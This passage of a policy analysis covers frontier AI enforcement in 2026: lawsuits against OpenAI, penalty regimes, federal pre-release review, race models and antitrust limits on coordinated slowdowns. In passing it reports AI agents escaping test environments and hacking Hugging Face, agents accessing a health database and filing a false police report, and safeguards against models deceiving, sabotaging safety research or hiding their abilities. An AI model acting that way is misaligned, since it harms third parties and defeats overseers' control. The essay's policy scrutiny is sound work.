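California Attorney General Bonta had announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical reports. Its spokesperson also objects that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

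Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls these "cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the figure refers to cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Other developers may conclude that carefully counting their failures gives authorities more to use against them.

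The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would partly address this problem by requiring officials who set a fine to consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and tried in good faith to comply. The penalty sections of the three state laws direct courts to consider severity but do not mention voluntary disclosure.

### Proving it

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk to stop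 them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

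A court would have to decide what the framework meant and then whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argues that the tests and expert judgement could not settle the question, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general might also have to prove that the model's training exceeded the law's compute threshold.

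The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no lawsuit over the release is publicly known. The Midas Project has the stronger argument on one point, which is that OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release if it knew the wording was unclear. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write clearly.

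*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Negligence is difficult to prove when experts do not agree on what a careful developer would do. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for documents, giving misleading information or denying it access to a model for evaluation, all of which are easier to prove.

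### How much a company could lose

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also cut its maximums to a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation there can now cost a developer $1 million, and each later one $3 million. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same amounts as New York and added a penalty of $1,000 a day for a large developer that operates without filing a statement of its owners and contacts.

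The EU caps penalties at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. H.R. 9917 would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

Suppose a company has $30 billion in annual revenue. It takes in about $82 million a day, or $57,000 a minute.

| Measure | Maximum penalty | Equivalent for this company |
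|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes of revenue |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 18 minutes, then 53 minutes |
| Illinois, for not filing the statement | $1,000 a day | About one second of revenue for each day |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover | $900 million, or 11 days of revenue |
| H.R. 9917, ordinary violation | $2 million a day | 2.4% of each day's revenue |
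| H.R. 9917, emergency orders | $20 million a day | 24% of each day's revenue |

A company weighing only the money would also consider its chance of getting caught. If skipping a safeguard would earn it an extra $200 million, and the authorities had a one-in-four chance of detecting and proving the breach, a fine would have to exceed $800 million to remove the incentive. The EU's maximum fine would be enough, but California's maximum for one violation would reduce the expected gain by only $250,000.

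Even a fine of $20 million a day might not be enough to make the company shut down a model. If the company earned half of its revenue from one model, turning that model off would cost it about $41 million a day in sales, although it would save the cost of running the model. Besides fines, H.R. 9917 would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

Penalties also depend on the size of the company. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the EU calculates its limit from the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a developer owned by a group with $400 billion in turnover could be fined $12 billion. The alternative limit of €15 million lets the EU fine a start-up with no revenue. The penalty sections of the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer in California must report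 a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Why the maximums are hard to compare

The maximum penalty under a "per violation" rule depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 does not specify whether a company that runs a model without a promised safeguard for 100 days has committed one violation or 100. If it has committed 100, the maximum would be $100 million rather than $1 million.

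California's suit against OpenAI could produce an even wider range of penalties, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If the court treated each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack, and counting each agent's conduct separately would bring the total for that attack to $3.5 million. If the court counted each person who saw a misleading safety claim, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion.

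Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because a failed test earns nothing directly but may contribute to a product that earns billions.

Damage to a company's reputation may cost it more than a fine. A bank that reads about AI agents escaping from a test may choose another supplier, whether or not a court finds a violation. But this pressure depends on publicity, so it falls hardest on companies whose failures become public, which may not be the ones with the most failures. It may also be weak if customers think every developer has the same problem.

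### Making the company change

SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. A company could pay the fine and continue the practice, although each further violation would risk another fine. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could require the company to change the practice. California's suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

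The judge would then have to decide what counts as secure. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably ask for a precise standard, but any precise standard might fail against next year's models. The order could require the company to pass regular break-out tests run by an outside assessor, who would update the tests as models improved. The court would not have to write technical rules itself, but it would depend on the assessor's skill and access.

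The European Commission can request corrective measures and fine a provider that fails to comply, and it does not need to go to court first. The provider can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The enforcement record

There is no public record of anyone paying a penalty under SB 53. California's case against OpenAI is the most important enforcement action so far over the behaviour of frontier models, but its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers a community). No court has ruled on either claim. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their frontier AI laws until January 2027.

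The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It must give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine, so a fine by the end of 2026 would be remarkably fast.

Most public enforcement has relied on laws that predate these models. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June under laws including the state's ban on deceptive trade practices, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The Associated Press reports that by November at least eight states were suing the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm.

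Private groups have also turned to general law. The frontier laws in New York and Illinois create no right for private parties to sue, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order rather than damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

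General laws appeal to prosecutors because they have no compute threshold and can apply to a company's conduct even if no one has died. SB 53, by contrast, may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. But under general laws, companies cannot easily tell in advance what a court will consider unfair, and a ruling may come years after the harm.

Disclosure laws could still help in such cases. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled people by claiming that it tested its models under strict control. A published safety framework gives a prosecutor more claims to compare with what the company did, even if the penalty comes from another law.

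### What regulators have to work with

The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence receives about $10 million a year, and its British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times that budget (Associated Press, 2026). The company in the earlier example would take in $10 million in just under three hours and the British institute's budget in about a day. Both bodies study and test models, but they are not enforcement agencies in the ordinary sense and cannot fine a developer for failing a test.

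State attorneys general can sue but have few specialists. In November 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that by February he was building up his office's expertise through a programme for AI oversight and accountability. Five investigators and lawyers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, which is the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

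Illinois requires large developers to share the full cost of administering its law, including any deficit from earlier years. New York also charges large developers. These fees could help regulators pay for engineers without a fight over the state budget, though a state salary may still not attract someone whom a frontier developer wants to hire.

The difference in legal access may matter more than the difference in money.

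| Authority | How it gets access | What it can do if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A legal power to demand documents and access to a model | Fine the company up to 3% of turnover |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cooperation with developers | Nothing directly |
| US federal government | Voluntary access before release | Apply pressure or use other laws, such as export controls |
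| California's attorney general | Subpoenas | Go to court |

The EU has the strongest formal position. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects a model poses a systemic risk. But the Commission needs staff who can run a useful evaluation once they have access to the model. An official with full access who cannot design a realistic test may learn less than a METR employee with partial access.

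A regulator also has to be willing to act against an important local industry. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI, which is some evidence that California is not too dependent on these companies to confront them.

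### The federal government's faster method

The US government moved much faster in June 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary because, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an executive order cannot create a licensing system unless a statute already authorizes it. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret.

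The government also used a compulsory power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew them for all users and restored them on 1 July. That summer, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks at the government's request. When De Mooy wrote in August, officials had approved about 100 organisations for access under the government's process but had not published how they chose them.

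An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description is almost literally true for Anthropic, because the order probably worked by requiring an export licence. It fits OpenAI less clearly, because the company could have refused the government's request. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days, and De Mooy thinks developers probably calculate that resisting would hurt them more than complying. For the few companies at the frontier, a request backed by the threat of such a loss works much like a licence requirement. One order and one request are not enough to show how the government would treat everyone else.

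The security case for reviewing models before release is strong. A model that can find unknown flaws in software could help criminals within hours of its release, and a fine imposed later would not recover what they stole. California took almost four months to sue after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the court has not yet ruled. De Mooy, who criticises the federal process, accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle, because governments have for decades reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

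Some secrecy is also reasonable, because if officials published their exact hacking tests, a developer could train its model to do badly on them. But officials can keep the tests secret and still disclose who must take them. De Mooy points out that encryption export rules have long stated the key lengths that trigger controls, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

Reviews before release can also miss dangers that arise during internal testing, as the Hugging Face attack did.

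The June order shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model quickly, without a new law or a long court case. But the criteria were unclear. Customers who had built services on Anthropic's models lost them without warning and had no published conditions for getting them back. A developer planning its next release could not tell which abilities would lead to a review, when the 30 days would begin or what would happen when they ended. The Associated Press reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, an approach that leaves companies to guess what one person will decide.

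De Mooy proposes published thresholds, written reasons for each decision, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and the results. These measures need not slow an emergency order, because the order could stay in force during an appeal. They would help Congress notice if officials treated one company more harshly than another.

Another of De Mooy's proposals is riskier. If the review period ended without a decision, the company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. This would stop officials from delaying a product indefinitely, but an agency with too few experts could run out of time and let a dangerous model through. A firm deadline therefore makes sense only if the government pays for enough people to meet it.

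## Competition between companies

A company deciding whether to follow a safety rule has to think about its competitors as well as the regulator. The argument that competition will defeat deference and transparency requirements runs as follows:

1. Safety measures take time, staff and computing power.
2. A company that releases its models later loses customers and investors.
3. Its rivals will not wait for it.
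4. Each company therefore cuts back on safety, even if all of them would prefer a slower and safer race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

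Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

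If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each chooses s = µ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team with little chance of winning has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
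| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the risk in the top row from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

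The model's result about information suggests that transparency requirements could make companies less careful. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. However, the information in the model is about capability. The model does not examine a law that made companies prove their precautions to each other, which might make them more careful. It also has no regulator and only a single winner, whereas the second-best AI company today can still earn billions.

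### A game with two companies

A simpler invented example shows when competing companies would keep a safety measure. Two companies share a market worth 100, and the measure costs 5. If only one company skips it, that company releases its product sooner and wins 70 per cent of the market. Each company that skips it also causes 10 in expected harm to both companies, for example through lawsuits and lost public trust.

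| | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 60 |
| A skips | A gets 60, B gets 15 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Whatever B does, A gains 15 by skipping, because it wins another 20 of the market and saves 5 but suffers 10 in harm. The same is true for B, so both skip, and each ends up with 30 instead of 45. A fine would make skipping the worse choice if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught came to more than 15.

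Now suppose the measure costs 1, a company that skips it alone wins 51 per cent of the market, and each company that skips it causes harm of 3 to both. If B complies, A gets 49 by complying and 48 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 45 by complying and 44 by skipping. A does better by complying in either case, and so does B, so both comply without a fine.

Whether companies comply with a measure therefore depends heavily on its burden, and also on who suffers the harm. If the harm of 3 fell entirely on the public, skipping the low-burden measure would be worth 51 and complying would be worth 49, so both companies would skip it. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would restore the incentive to comply.

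Customers and insurers can discourage a company from skipping precautions, as a fine would. In the first game, a company would comply if skipping them cost it more than 15 in lost contracts and higher premiums. A hospital might well pay more for a reliable model, but neither the hospital nor its insurer can reward precautions it cannot see. Requiring companies to disclose their precautions would help, provided somebody checked the disclosures.

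Companies also compete year after year, so each can punish a rival that cheats. If both would respond to one violation by skipping the measure forever, complying is worth 45 a round, while cheating is worth 60 in the first round and 30 in each later round. Complying is better if a company values the next round more than half as much as the current one. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development does not meet the conditions for this kind of cooperation, which include patient players and actions that everyone can observe. Outside evaluators could make violations easier to see, but they could not make a company patient if it expected one breakthrough to put it permanently ahead.

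### What safety measures cost

The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that had this overhead on everything it ran, and could not get more chips, would get about a sixth less work from the chips it had. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

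Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Smaller research projects continued, which should recover some of the lost time.

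These precautions go far beyond what the disclosure laws require. No public figure seems to exist for what a developer spends on its safety framework and model reports, but it is probably tiny compared with the cost of a fifth more computing.

It is less clear that a company would lose its market through a short delay. Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models for 19 days in June 2026 under a government order. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so investors evidently did not think the withdrawal had ruined the company. However, customers may forgive a delay ordered by the government more readily than one a company chooses out of caution, and a six-month delay might have a different effect.

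### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

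Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had been slow to act. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

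Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
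| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its risks are contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but the company would make that decision itself. The promise to copy a rival's safeguard depends on how burdensome the safeguard is, much as one would expect from the two-company game.

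Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

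A company can apply such clauses sensibly only if it knows what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Independent evaluators at every frontier company could supply it by reporting on each company's precautions without revealing its latest capabilities, which would avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues identified.

Companies sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. In November Anthropic delayed a model although it had already removed its promise to pause, and OpenAI accepted large costs after the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some now consider all such pledges worthless, which goes too far given these examples. In the first game, a company would comply without a fine if it expected to suffer more than 25 in harm from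 skipping. A serious incident can raise that estimate quickly, but the estimate can fall again once the incident fades from memory, and the company can then change its voluntary policy.

### What companies have lobbied for

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the less demanding law that followed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

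Companies opposed the more burdensome bill more strongly, as one would expect from the game. SB 53 required documents that several of them already published, so it added little work for those companies and imposed the same duty on rivals that published less.

Some of the industry's money has gone to opposing state AI laws altogether. Early backers of the political fund Leading the Future include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. A year later Brockman was calling for shared limits on AI. Both positions could be sincere, since someone may support national rules and oppose state ones, but legislators have reason to consider what a company's leaders fund as well as what they write.

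In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The statement is evidence that many people inside the companies would welcome a shared way to slow development, but it did not commit anyone to using one.

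### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

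Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block one that posed unacceptable risks.
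- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop the training or use of a model that did not meet the safety and security standards for its level of capability.

A waiting period before a new AI model helps design the next one would give researchers time to study it. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

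Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. Waiting 14 days before using each model for capability research would take up about 12 per cent of the time before the next model arrived, and waiting 90 days would take up 75 per cent. The company could keep using the previous model during the wait, so its research would slow by less than these percentages. It could still fall well behind if it waited 90 days and its rivals did not. Voluntary action may be enough for a 14-day wait, but a 90-day wait probably needs a law.

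Amodei also argues for a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they help a company recruit. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. There is some support for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of the first one. But a framework is easy to copy. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

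Another objection in the essay is that a company determined to do the minimum could easily game the risk assessments. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its voluntary policy. Independent audits would make gaming harder if the auditors could reject an assessment, and Amodei's proposal to let officials block a model would give a rejection some force.

Amodei would keep existing liability law, so a company that obeyed the new rules would still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. In 2025, Amodei campaigned against a proposal in Congress to preempt, or override, state safety rules without replacing them with federal ones.

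Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a much stricter limit, a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

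In the first game, both companies would gain 15 by agreeing to comply, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint slowdown looks like an agreement to limit output.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the outcome would depend largely on how a court classified the agreement. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, are illegal "per se", so the court does not consider their benefits. Lawfare warns that a coordinated pause could fall into that category.

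Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. An engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal in Amodei's September essay within hours of its publication. The suit gives executives a reason to be careful about what they say to each other, even though public support for the same idea is not necessarily an agreement.

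Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Their concern is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss a delay could also discuss prices or how to keep out a new competitor. Government officials could reduce that danger by attending the meetings and publishing the resulting limits.

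Companies can do much without a waiver. Each can decide on its own to delay a model or admit evaluators. According to Holland & Knight, a court would also look more favourably on companies that funded safety research together but set their own timetables. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. US courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for such a law.

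### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

Common rules remove the disadvantage of being careful, but they can also keep out new companies. Suppose a start-up could win 4 of the market's 100 in the first game. If the measure costs every company 5 regardless of size, the start-up will not enter. The two established companies might then support the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

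The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this charge against Anthropic. It reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. That would be less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, but half for one with $400 million. A smaller company would presumably need a smaller evaluation, though the cost would not shrink in proportion, because testing a powerful model takes much the same work whoever owns it.

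The charge is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier models. A start-up with a much less capable model would not have to wait 90 days or admit evaluators, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. Some of Anthropic's proposals, including its lower compute threshold, would also burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The waiting period would most burden whichever company was ahead.

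A rule can reduce risk even if it benefits its sponsor, so a legislature cannot judge a rule solely by who proposed it. To limit the burden on smaller companies, it can exempt those well behind the frontier and charge the others for audits in proportion to their revenue. It can also have the regulator choose the evaluators, so that a large developer cannot make its preferred contractor the one that every other company has to pay.

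## Differences between jurisdictions

If Congress made every frontier company wait 60 days before using a new model, the rule would not bind a developer in Hangzhou, and American companies that sell in Europe would still answer to the EU's AI Office. Such differences cause three problems. A company may be unable to obey two jurisdictions' rules at once. It may avoid a strict rule by moving, or by withholding its product where the rule applies. And a government may refuse to restrain its own companies for fear that another country's will overtake them. A federal law could settle a conflict between California's rules and New York's, but it would not remove the US government's fear that Chinese companies will overtake American ones.

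### Whether companies leave or adapt

A company can rarely avoid these laws by moving its headquarters, because most of them depend on where it does business. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained, so a company can avoid it only by giving up its EU customers.

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its 2025 licence for the Llama 4 models also withheld the multimodal versions from companies based in the EU. But Meta's main dispute with European regulators was over using people's posts as training data, which is a matter of privacy law, so these decisions are poor evidence that a duty to publish a safety framework would drive developers out of a jurisdiction.

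Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in December 2026 that some services might leave American states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was most concerned about smaller businesses, which the frontier AI laws mostly exempt.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become the default elsewhere, because companies want access to the EU's large market and find it cheaper to make one product than two. The effect should be stronger for some AI rules than for others. A developer is unlikely to train separate frontier models for Europe and Texas, so a rule about training or safeguards would probably benefit users everywhere. A disclosure rule is easier to confine to one jurisdiction, since a company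 can send the EU's AI Office an unredacted report and publish a much shorter one in California.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most of the leading American companies thus accepted commitments that no American law required, but signing does not show how far they apply those commitments to models they do not release in Europe.

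The evidence that legislators copy each other is clearer. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, used California's threshold of 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The main federal bill also takes its definition of a frontier model and much of its definition of catastrophic risk from California. Copying reduces conflicts between laws but also spreads their faults, including a compute threshold that many of the best models now fall below.

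### Floors and ceilings in American law

A federal law that preempts state law can set a floor or a ceiling. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Congress has so far declined to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

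An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, makes this objection to the order and to a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. But pressure can weaken or stop state legislation without a court ruling. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the original act. In Utah, which had a Republican legislature, HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House, also Republican, wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

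The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would write preemption of state law into statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would bar states from setting stricter requirements than the federal ones, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would allow them to.

| | Executive Order 14365 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's revised outline |
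|---|---|---|---|
| How it affects state law | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | Overrides it directly, if enacted | Overrides it directly, if enacted |
| Which state rules | AI laws the administration considers onerous | Duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Weaker rules |
| What happens to stricter state rules | They are the main target | They fall | They survive |
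| Position in late November 2026 | In force | Before the House | No full text published |

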